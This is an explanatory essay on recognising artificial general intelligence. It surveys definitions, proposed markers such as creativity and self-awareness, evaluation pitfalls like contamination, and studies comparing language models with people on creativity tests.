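# Recognising artificial general intelligence: creativity, versatility, contextual communication and self-awareness as markers

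## What artificial general intelligence means and why people look for markers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which humans the system must match and on which tasks, and there is no accepted test. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, nevertheless suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was close, according to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

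The opposite of general AI is narrow AI, a program built for one kind of task. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that Deep Blue could not apply its skill to other problems without substantial reprogramming. Their other example is IBM's Watson, which in 2011 beat two all-time champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but wrongly answered a question about Chicago's airports that any frequent flier could have answered. Moving Watson's technology to insurance or call-center work would have taken so much re-engineering that they compare it to performing brain surgery on a person for each new kind of task.

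Large language models made this division harder to keep. A large language model is an AI system trained to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and most current general-purpose AI rests on such models. Although this is nominally a single task, as narrow as chess, doing it well takes considerable knowledge of grammar and the world, and the finished model will attempt almost anything a user can put into words. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI therefore arrived with language, and that a system's level of intelligence is separate from its generality. The first large language models, for example, were general despite being barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow.

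Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare AI systems. Some popular benchmarks are human exams, such as the SAT or the bar exam. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that such tests cannot distinguish a machine that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do many other things too, but a machine with the same score may not be able to.

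### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about future wars. Gubrud worried about what would happen once machines could run factories and armies. The paper defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that equals or exceeds the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can stand in for human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Examples included running a mine, flying an airplane and planning a battle. The paper added that such systems need not be "conscious" or have any other competence that their work did not require.

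The term was later coined again, independently. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he emailed friends for ideas and that Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) date this to 2001 in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework that Legg co-wrote, and add that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel remembers "2002 or so". The obvious alternative was "strong AI", but philosophers already used that phrase for a thesis about whether machines have minds, and its antonym would have made Deep Blue "weak" despite its strength at chess.

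Goertzel and Pennachin's book *Artificial General Intelligence* (2006) is cited by most people as 2007, its copyright date. Its definition covered systems that solve complex problems in a variety of contexts, learn to solve problems their builders did not have in mind, and have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". Some kind of self-awareness was therefore in the definition almost from the start, but its place was not very secure. *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the book's opening chapter by Pennachin and Goertzel, lists five abilities an AGI should have, and all five concern solving problems and learning.

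The term "artificial general intelligence" caught on among researchers who felt their field had narrowed to games and other single tasks. They held their own conferences from 2008 and started a journal in 2009, according to Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*. But Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the term worked as "a pejorative" for other people's research, some of which later also proved useful for general systems.

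### Three definitions in current use

In its charter, OpenAI uses AGI to mean "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) praise this definition because it doesn't depend on how the system works inside and offers money as a possible measure. They object that some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. The wording also implies that a system must be put to work before it counts as AGI, and law or ethics might prevent that for reasons unrelated to what the system can do.

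In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) describe an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results. The standard is one educated individual rather than the combined expertise of all educated adults, and it excludes physical skills. They call this "human-level AI", as opposed to "economy-level AI", and do not intend it to predict which jobs machines will take over.

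A third family of definitions is about learning. Morris and colleagues quote the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who says an AGI is not specialized but "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". The ARC Prize, which runs puzzle tests for AI systems, adds that the system should pick up any skill a human can without needing vastly more practice. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, similarly says in Musser's article that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet first.

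The same machine can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. A system that could already do most paid office work when it was released, but learned nothing new afterwards, could meet OpenAI's definition and would fail the one based on learning. A system with the abilities of one well-educated adult would meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but might still fall well short of outperforming professionals at most jobs. Morris and colleagues try to rank the rival definitions on a scale of performance. They place the view of Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that existing language models were already AGIs, at the "Emerging" level, comparable to an unskilled human. Shanahan's definition best fits "Competent", the level of the median skilled adult, and OpenAI's fits "Exceptional", the top one percent.

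### What a marker is for

One way to avoid the dispute over definitions is to name a single task that only an AGI could do. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) lists several. The coffee test comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who predicted that no robot would ever manage to make coffee in a home it had not seen before. Goertzel proposed having a robot enroll at a university and earn a degree the same way human students do. Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, proposed testing whether machines can do the jobs people do.

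A single task is a weak marker of general intelligence because engineers can build a system specifically for it. One example is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a text conversation. Pennachin and Goertzel considered passing it sufficient, but not necessary, for general intelligence. By 2023, language models could pass some versions of the test, and Morris and colleagues judged it clearly insufficient because, in practice, passing it often depends on how easily people are fooled.

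A marker is an observable ability proposed as evidence that a system is an AGI. Morris and colleagues note that we can show a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Success proves much less, because there may always be another task that the system would fail. It therefore helps to use several markers that fail for different reasons. Creativity, versatility, communication in context and self-awareness are four common candidates, though no single authority endorses them as a set.

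Creativity would help to rule out memory as the explanation for a system's correct answers. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it may be remembering a correct answer, but work that is both new and good is harder to explain by memory. Adams and colleagues say they would hesitate to call a system human-level if it answered questions far better than Watson but could not form a new concept when the situation called for one. After trying OpenAI's Astra model, Goertzel told Musser that it lacks a creative spark and only does faster what Goertzel could do alone. That is one user's impression, and it is weaker evidence against AGI than it seems, because a system can match humans without doing things that no human could.

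The word "general" refers to versatility, so versatility is a large part of what AGI means, more than a sign of it. Special-purpose engineering can produce excellent performance on one task, but it is much harder to achieve success on many unrelated tasks that way, particularly when some are new to the system. The standard has to be human breadth, which has limits. Pennachin and Goertzel observe that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but far better when the same problem is presented in a familiar social setting. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further, telling Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because some abilities come at the expense of others. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. This is a good objection to treating general intelligence as one quantity,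 but a weaker objection to a definition that lists human abilities and checks each one separately.

Communication in context means working out what a speaker means and replying in a way that suits the situation. "It's cold in here" can be a remark about the temperature or a request to close the window, depending on the circumstances. Telling which requires some grasp of what the speaker knows and wants, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Communicating well in context is evidence of general intelligence that fluency cannot provide, because developers train language models to produce fluent text.

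Self-awareness is the most ambiguous of the four markers. If it means consciousness, it is of little use as a marker. Morris and colleagues exclude consciousness from their definition and note that science has no agreed method for detecting it in machines. The more testable meaning is metacognition, a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control that thinking. A system with good metacognition can tell a sound answer from a guess and recognise when to ask for help. This matters for generality because such a system will keep meeting tasks its makers never checked, and it needs to recognise which ones are beyond its abilities.

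### Which frameworks include which markers

All four markers appear in the list of 14 areas of competency that Adams and colleagues drew up after a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee. "Building/Creation" includes forming novel concepts and verbal invention. Communication is a separate area, and appropriateness comes under social interaction. Self-awareness and theory of mind both come under "Modeling Self/Other". Adams and colleagues call the list a rough heuristic for inventing test tasks and say that cognitive science could not yet support a rigorous one. The overlap therefore shows that the ideas behind the four markers are old, but not that anyone has validated them.

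| Framework | Creativity | Versatility | Communication in context | Self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel and Pennachin (definition) | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, as self-understanding |
| Adams and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues | Yes, for a future benchmark | Yes, as generality | Partly: language, social intelligence, theory of mind | Partly: knowing its own limits |
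| Hendrycks and colleagues | No heading; fluency of ideas only | Yes | Partly: theory of mind, natural conversation | No heading |
| Burnell and colleagues | No separate faculty | Yes | Yes, as social cognition | Partly: metacognition |

Creativity is the odd case because Google DeepMind seems less keen on it as a marker than it was. In 2023, Morris and colleagues wanted an AGI benchmark to measure creativity. Three of them, including Legg, also co-wrote the 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues, which divides cognition into ten faculties and does not make creativity one of them. Burnell and colleagues explain that researchers still disagree about what creativity is and how to measure it. The usual criterion is that a creative product must be both novel and of high quality, but quality is subjective, varies from field to field, and is hardest to judge when the product is unlike anything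 before it. They add that novelty and quality may just be features of intelligent behavior in general, which would leave nothing separate to measure.

These are mostly reasons why creativity is hard to test, and they do not show that an AGI could do without it. Burnell and colleagues propose measuring its components instead: world knowledge, problem solving and cognitive flexibility. When they discuss creativity, they say cognitive flexibility includes both switching between modes of thinking and producing many distinct ideas, but the definition in their full taxonomy mentions only the switching. The closest thing to creativity left in the taxonomy is "knowledge discovery", a kind of problem solving that involves generating new hypotheses, experiments and solutions in science, so writing a poem or a joke would have to be assessed under another heading.

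## Setting the standard before any test is run

After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither executive named a definition, a test or a threshold.

Nobody can check or refute a claim like that. Choosing a standard after seeing the results makes things worse, because a judge can usually find one that gives the answer they wanted. This happens in both directions. Musser describes how AI researchers used to redraw the line between machine and human after each advance to keep the two apart, whereas the leading labs now try to erase it.

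### Which people to compare with

"Human-level" could refer to the median adult, an adult who finished secondary school, a well-educated adult or a top expert. The median adult is the most literal reading. Hardly anyone doubts that ordinary adults are generally intelligent, so it seems unfair to require more of a machine. But some adults do badly on a test only because they never had the schooling it assumes, and outscoring them is weak evidence of a system's abilities.

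Burnell and colleagues therefore propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a US high-school diploma. They reason that real-world situations draw on knowledge people usually develop through formal education. The "well-educated adult" of Hendrycks and colleagues is a higher standard than the phrase suggests. They explain that a full score represents someone who has mastered everything they test, which a college degree does not guarantee.

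Comparing machines with top experts is a reasonable way to judge whether they can replace specialists, but a poor test of generality, since almost every human would fail it. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they think that critics often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence, and that no individual knows everything or solves every problem. They conclude that current language models are already AGIs. One can accept their standard without accepting that conclusion, which also depends on what the models can do.

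A modest-sounding baseline can also become very demanding when a judge applies it to many abilities at once. Suppose a system has to beat the median person on each of ten abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would manage this, because one half multiplied by itself ten times is 1/1,024. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the true share is larger, though still well under half.

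Morris and colleagues' scale has a similar effect. They compare a system's performance on a task only with that of adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing would be judged against that of fluent, literate English speakers. This is sensible for any single task, but across many tasks the system has to match typical Polish speakers at Polish, typical accountants at accounting, and so on, which no single person can do.

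For most claims about AGI, adults with a secondary education seem the easiest baseline to defend, because researchers can recruit them and they are plainly capable of general thought. The judge should still say whether the system must reach their median on every ability or only on average. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, evaluators should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any important differences between the human test and the AI test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that only 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline.

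### Which tasks count

Most definitions of AGI leave out physical tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". Chen and colleagues cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech without being any less intelligent. But Hawking grew up with a working body, so his example shows that someone can use intelligence without much movement and leaves open whether a mind could acquire it that way.

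Morris and colleagues think some cognitive tasks may need knowledge that a system can only get by acting in the physical world. But if so, a system without a body should fail those tasks, and the judge would find out without adding physical ones. The main reason to include physical tasks is that the claim covers them. "Most economically valuable work" arguably includes plumbing and nursing, so a judge who tests only office work would be testing a narrower claim.

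### The argument that "human-level" is undefined

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that the choice of tasks matters so much that "human-level" does not refer to a definite property. People differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools. Nobody has settled which tasks to include, how to combine the scores or how much time and computing power to allow. Majumdar also argues that human competence is narrower than it looks, because it reflects the surroundings people adapted to. For example, people fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine.

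Majumdar then builds a formal definition. A system A can be an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution μ that fixes how often each task comes up, a measure of performance Π, and a budget B of time, computing power and other resources. The definition has nine conditions, including the ability to learn, to transfer skills and to judge one's own chances of success. The most basic condition is breadth:

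P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ, for a task τ drawn at random from μ.

Here θ is the pass mark and δ is the share of failures the judge will tolerate. If δ is 5%, the system must pass at least 95% of tasks, counting common tasks more heavily than rare ones.

Majumdar's first theorem is that changing μ can flip the verdict. The proof takes one task that the system does well and another that it does badly, and sets the pass mark between the two scores. The system then passes if μ contains only the first task and fails if μ contains only the second.

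This is a weak basis for the conclusion, because a single task can't test generality. By the same method, Deep Blue would pass the breadth condition if chess were the only task, and every human would fail it if the only task were multiplying twenty-digit numbers mentally. Majumdar accepts something like the second result and writes that humans do not satisfy any formal notion of generality. But people don't use "human-level" to mean a standard that ordinary people fail.

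More importantly, the verdict can flip depending on which reasonable collection of tasks a judge chooses. Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 29 of the 30 points for general knowledge, literacy and mathematics, but none of the ten for storing new long-term memories. A judge who cared mostly about school subjects would have placed it much closer to AGI than one who cared mostly about memory.

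Majumdar also overstates the fragility of verdicts by claiming that arbitrarily small changes to the mix of tasks can overturn them. This is true only when the system's failure rate is already close to the limit. Suppose the judge tolerates 5% failures and the system fails 1% of the time. Replacing 4% of the mix with tasks that the system always fails raises its failure rate to just under 5%, so it still meets the breadth condition.

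A further theorem is that no program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI by inspecting its code. It relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that rules out such a program for every nontrivial property of what programs compute. But programmers often prove that a particular program will stop running, even though no general method can determine this for every program. A judge of AGI has one system to assess, and can estimate its failure rate from a sample of tasks.

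Majumdar's argument still gives good reason to require anyone who claims AGI to name the tasks and the budget. Majumdar calls forecasts of AGI's arrival "category errors", but a forecast that specifies both is meaningful on Majumdar's own terms. A judge can also write down several reasonable ways of weighting the tasks and calculate the result under each. If the system passes under all of them, the relativity of AGI makes little practical difference to the verdict. If it passes under only some, the judge should report which.

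### The model or the whole system

Developers usually surround a language model with a harness, software that supplies memory and tools and sets the order of its requests. Burnell and colleagues recommend judging the whole system, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and because a model without its tools does not behave like the product people use. They admit that, oddly, the same model then seems to become more intelligent when it gets a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

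GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same set of puzzles. Tools can also change what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues note that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical memory, the test measures only its ability to search. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". Their main example is a model that cannot form long-term memories and makes up for it by rereading a huge amount of text each time. They argue that this is inefficient and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks.

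Still, the whole system seems the right thing to judge, provided that it stays the same from test to test. If engineers build a new harness for every benchmark, some of the versatility belongs to the engineers. The same rule prevents a company from pooling the achievements of different models. Within days of the September claims, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model produced the solution, and that Astra formalized and verified the proof. The solution is therefore much weaker evidence of what Astra can do than of what OpenAI can build.

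Burnell and colleagues say the people in the comparison should get the same tools as the machine. Morris and colleagues would instead decide task by task which tools people get. For instance, they would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a person using modern driver-assistance technology, since that is the realistic alternative.

### Behavior or the process behind it

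Morris et al., Burnell et al. and Chen et al. all judge a system by what it can do, whether or not it works like a brain. This avoids disputes about real understanding that no test can currently settle. It also avoids ruling out a capable machine just because it is built differently.

One objection is that language models are less mysterious than people, because engineers built them and know that they learned by predicting text. But knowing how a model was trained is not enough to know which problems it can solve. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says in Johnson's summary that researchers "do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

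A better reason to care about the process is that it helps predict behavior. A program that has only memorized an exam will fail on new questions. Bean and colleagues say that for many abilities, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as whether the answer is correct. A sensible compromise is to define AGI by behavior and use evidence about the process to judge whether good performance will continue on new tasks.

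### Necessary, sufficient and informative markers

A marker is necessary if every AGI would have it, so a system that lacks it is not an AGI. A marker is sufficient if only an AGI could have it, so one clear pass is enough to show that a system is an AGI. Most proposed markers are only informative, meaning that AGIs would pass more often than other systems.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a pass is worth:

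P(AGI | pass) = P(pass | AGI) × P(AGI) ÷ P(pass)

Suppose a judge thinks before the test that there is a 20% chance that a system is an AGI, and that 90% of AGIs and 60% of other systems would pass. Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 would be AGIs, of which 180 would pass. Of the other 800, 480 would pass. AGIs would therefore account for 180 of the 660 passes, so a pass should raise the judge's estimate from 20% to only about 27%.

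Now suppose that only 10% of the other systems would pass. The 180 AGIs that pass are then joined by only 80 other systems, and the probability that a passing system is an AGI rises to about 69%. AGIs do equally well on both tests, so the difference comes entirely from how often other systems pass. Announcements of high scores almost never include that figure.

Failing a test can be more informative than passing it. On the easier test, 20 of the AGIs and 320 of the other systems fail, so a failure lowers the probability that a system is an AGI from 20% to about 6%. This changes the odds more than a pass does. A test like this therefore works fairly well as a necessary marker but badly as a sufficient one.

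These percentages are invented, and nobody can measure how often true AGIs pass a test while people still disagree about whether any exist. Human pass rates are a rough substitute. The other figure is easier to investigate, because evaluators can give the test to programs that nobody considers general. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, using a creativity test in which people name words that are as unrelated as possible. A simple program that picks words by their numerical distance from one another scored 94.1, compared with averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models. A high score on that test clearly does not require anything like general intelligence.

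### Tests that mislead on machines

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after, and it depends on who is taking the test. In the digit span test, an examiner reads out a string of digits and the person repeats it. Most adults manage about seven. Psychologists include the test in intelligence assessments because people have to hold information in mind while they reason, and the amount they can hold limits their thinking.

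Schapiro and colleagues argue that researchers have to validate a test within the population they want to measure, even if it already works for people. They use digit span as an example of a test that would be inappropriate for machines, because working memory does not limit machines' intelligence as it limits ours. A language model can repeat a hundred digits because they stay in the text it is processing, and it can still reason badly.

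Hendrycks and colleagues include the recall of short sequences of digits and words in their AGI score. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 full marks for working memory in text, although the two models differed greatly in reasoning. The recall test is defensible as a necessary marker, because a system that could not keep track of a few digits would have a serious defect. But it can't support the further conclusion that psychologists draw from it in people.

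Exams made for humans can mislead in less obvious ways. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers. Tests can also penalize a model for irrelevant difficulties, such as the special answer format that about a fifth of the benchmarks in their review required. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity.

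### False passes and false failures

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers are in a system's training data, so the system may pass by remembering them. Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math problems. Scores dropped significantly when researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, which suggests that contamination had inflated scores on the original ones. This can happen without any cheating, because public questions spread across the internet and developers gradually settle on techniques that suit a popular benchmark.

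The best protection is a held-out test, whose questions the evaluators keep private. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest rephrasing questions, or asking similar but distinct ones, and checking whether the score falls.

The opposite error comes from weak elicitation, when evaluators fail to get the system's best performance, perhaps because they used a clumsy prompt, withheld a tool or allowed too little time. Morris and colleagues judged that the image generator DALL-E 2 could draw at an expert level, but that most users never saw this because they did not know how to prompt it. Evaluators can also miss an ability by allowing too few attempts. Bean and colleagues describe an experiment in which the models could do the tasks but usually didn't, so the best scores came from answers they produced only rarely.

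Trying to fix one error can cause the other. An evaluator who worries about false failures may keep adjusting the prompt until it contains much of the solution. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers complained that GPT-6 Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimization. A fair rule allows any help that carries no information about the particular test, such as more time or a working memory store, and requires the evaluator to choose that help before seeing the private questions.

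Both errors change the numbers in Bayes' rule. Contamination lets more ordinary systems pass, which could turn the good test above into the poor one and reduce the probability of AGI after a pass from 69% to 27%. Weak elicitation makes a failure weaker evidence against AGI. If only half of true AGIs passed the good test because of poor prompting, a failure would lower the probability to about 12% instead of about 3%.

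### What to write down before testing

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which collects published advice on AI evaluation, recommends recording the test plan before running the test, a practice called pre-registration. For a claim of AGI, the record should contain at least the following.

- **The claim.** Which definition of AGI is at issue, which tasks it covers, and whether these include physical ones.
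- **The people.** Who they are, how many, how they were recruited, and which tools and instructions they get.
- **The system.** The exact version of the model, its harness and tools, and its limits on time and cost. All of these stay fixed across the tests.
- **The tests.** What ability each test measures, why it should measure that ability in a machine, and whether the marker is necessary, sufficient or informative.
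- **The safeguards.** How the evaluators will check for contamination, how much effort they will put into prompting, and how many times they will repeat each task.
- **The pass mark.** The score required on each ability, the weighting of the tasks, and the margin of error.
- **The odds.** The judge's probability before testing, with estimates of how often AGIs and other systems would pass.

The pass mark is the hardest part of the standard to justify. Morris and colleagues expect an AGI to pass a very high percentage of tasks but probably not all, since people are inconsistent too, and they decline to name a figure. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and said in advance that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The threshold of eight is somewhat arbitrary, but anyone can check whether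 a system has reached it.

Some plans will turn out to be wrong. A question may have two correct answers, or a tool may break halfway through. The judge can then correct the plan, but should record what changed and why, and publish the results with and without the change.

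## Testing creativity

Psychologists usually call an idea creative if it is both novel and appropriate, meaning that it works for its purpose. For example, a proof has to be correct, and a new use for a brick has to be something a brick could do. A random string of letters is almost certainly new but useless, and a good bread recipe is useful but very old, so neither meets the definition.

Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist, distinguished in *The Creative Mind* (1990) between ideas that are new to the person who has them and ideas that are new to the world. A child who works out a known theorem without help has been creative in the first sense. It is hard to credit a language model with the same creativity, because its training data may have included the theorem. Ideas that are new to the world are safer evidence of creativity, although most people rarely have an important one.

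Boden also described three kinds of creativity. Combining joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as in a metaphor. Exploring finds something nobody had noticed within an established style or set of rules, such as a new chess opening. Transforming changes the rules, which allows people to have thoughts that were previously impossible. Schapiro and colleagues give Einstein's relativity and Copernicus's sun-centered astronomy as the standard examples.

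Ordinary adults combine ideas all the time, and many explore in their jobs and hobbies, but hardly anyone transforms a field. If ordinary adults are the baseline, an AGI should be able to combine and explore, but requiring it to transform a field as well would demand more than human-level ability.

### Naming unrelated words

Researchers test creativity either with short exercises or by judging finished work. In one popular exercise, the Alternative Uses Task, people list unusual uses for a common object such as a brick. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, gave it to ChatGPT-4o and 81 psychology students. The model's ideas were more original than those of the less creative students but less original than those of the more creative ones. However, people have been posting uses for bricks online for years,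 so a model may repeat ideas from its training data instead of producing new ones.

The Divergent Association Task is newer, and it needs no human raters. The psychologist Jay Olson and colleagues published it in 2021. People name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, and a program scores the first seven valid ones. The program represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers calculated from the contexts in which the word appears in a huge body of text. Words with related meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this: it is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The score is

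DAT = 100 × the mean of (1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)) over all pairs of words wᵢ and wⱼ.

Suppose someone names only three words, and the three pairs they form have similarities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Subtracting each from 1 gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.7, so the score is 70. Seven words make 21 pairs, so one closely related pair, such as "cat" and "dog", lowers the average only a little.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 100,000 people on this test. GPT-4 scored above the human average, and Google's Gemini Pro scored about the same as the average person. In a wider set of models released up to June 2025, several scored above the human average, but none matched the average score of the top half of people.

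Only about a fifth of people reach the average of the top half, if scores follow a bell curve, so this result does not mean that half of all people beat the best model. When the researchers raised GPT-4's temperature setting, which makes its choice of words more random, it averaged 85.6, better than 72% of the people.

The study came out in January 2026, but its main models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones score higher. Schapiro and colleagues measured averages of 91.7 for GPT-5.4 and 91.2 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 78.4 (standard deviation 6.4) for their human sample. Both models were about two standard deviations above the human average, a level only a few people in a hundred would reach. The two studies used different samples of people, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the best models probably no longer trail the top half of people on this test.

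*Human versus Machine Creativity* (Shen and Uzzi, 2026) reported another large comparison in Nature Human Behaviour. According to HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026), the team tested 10,000 people and collected 200,000 AI responses. People and AI both averaged about 79, but people's scores ranged from around 35 to 95, while AI scores ranged only from 70 to 85. Haipeng Shen attributes the equal averages to models learning from human writing, which he says should make them match the human average. This explanation doesn't fit the newer results very well, since GPT-5.4 also learned from human writing.

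### What a high score is worth

The very simple program that scored 94.1 on this test in Schapiro and colleagues' study starts with a random noun, then repeatedly adds whichever of about 42,000 nouns is least similar, on average, to those already chosen. The comparison with people is slightly uneven because the researchers averaged three sets of word vectors for the program but had human scores from only one. However, the gap of almost 16 points is too large for that to matter much.

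An even simpler program can score well. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, drew nouns at random from a dictionary database and scored them with different word vectors from the usual ones. No family of language models beat the random nouns at any temperature. Random nouns score very well because the formula rewards novelty and has no term for appropriateness.

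The same researchers also told models to maximize their score on the Divergent Association Task, referring to it by name. Most model families scored higher than they had with the ordinary instructions, probably because their training data included material about the test. This makes their scores even harder to compare with those of people who had never heard of it.

To fix this, Nakajima and colleagues propose a conditional version of the test, in which the words must also relate to a cue. For the cue "unity", one model's answers included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Random nouns fail this version because they are unrelated to the cue. The smaller model families often scored as the most creative, while the advanced ones gave less varied answers that stayed close to the cue.

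Schapiro and colleagues compared models' scores on several tests with the quality of what the models produced. The conditional version did not significantly predict the quality of their creative writing, their scientific ideas or anything else measured, even though it seems like a better test because it covers both halves of the definition. The original version predicted creative writing on all three benchmarks they used, and still did so after they removed the part of the writing scores that a test of general knowledge and reasoning could explain.

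A test that random nouns can pass can still predict good writing, because language models don't answer at random. Among models that are following the instructions, those that find more distant words also tend to write better stories. Similarly, height helps to predict which basketball players are good, even though a ladder is taller than any of them. The test may therefore be useful for ranking similar models but useless for deciding whether a machine is as creative as a person.

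The Remote Associates Test, another popular exercise, fails for a different reason. The task is to find one word that links three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "swiss" and "cake". Models that do well on it also write better, but this relationship largely disappears after controlling for general ability. The test therefore mostly identifies capable models, and there are more direct ways to do that.

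The evidence from people isn't very strong either. Schapiro and colleagues cite reviews in which scores on the Alternative Uses Task correlated at only about 0.2 with people's reports of their own creative achievements, so the scores account for about 4% of the variation in those reports. Scores on the Divergent Association Task correlate moderately with scores on the Alternative Uses Task, which connects them to creative work only rather indirectly.

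### The same answers again and again

Schapiro and colleagues asked each model 40 times for ten words. GPT-5.4, the top scorer, included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers. Raising the temperature did not reduce this repetition, and at the highest setting the word appeared in all 40 answers. Models varied widely in how many different words they used across their 40 answers, out of a possible 400.

| Model | Average score | Different words in 40 answers |
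|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.7 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.6 | 131 |
| Command R+ | 87.7 | 351 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.1 | 13 |

Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, beat the human average while giving nearly the same list of words every time. This repetition can't be seen from a single answer. None of the tests in the study significantly predicted how varied a model's output was, even though the Divergent Association Task is supposed to measure divergence.

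Much of the sameness seems to come from instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Schapiro and colleagues compared five models before and after this training. The models' average score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the average number of different words fell from 296 to 97. Instruction tuning does not always have this effect. Command R+, a model from Cohere, had a high score and rarely repeated itself.

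Other researchers find the same repetitiveness. According to HKU Bulletin, the Nature Human Behaviour team counted 577 different words in a random draw of 1,000 from people, and 181 in a draw of the same size from AI. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found "ocean" in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's answers, whereas people's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. Models from all the major developers also gave repetitive answers in work by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, Neuroscience News reports.

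This lack of variety is weaker evidence against AGI than it looks, because these comparisons set many answers from one model against single answers from thousands of people. A person who took the test forty times, forgetting each attempt before the next, might also keep repeating a few favorite words. The standard for AGI is usually one person, whose answers wouldn't be expected to vary as much as a crowd's. The lack of variety matters much more for its effect on a culture in which millions of people get their ideas from the same few models.

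However, it makes a high score harder to interpret. Schapiro and colleagues suggest that a model could score well by reciting a memorized list, by running something like the simple word-picking program inside its network, or through a general ability to connect distant ideas. Only the last should carry over to other creative work. A model that produces almost the same list every time may be reciting, so the judge should at least ask for several answers before giving a model credit.

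### A broader set of tasks

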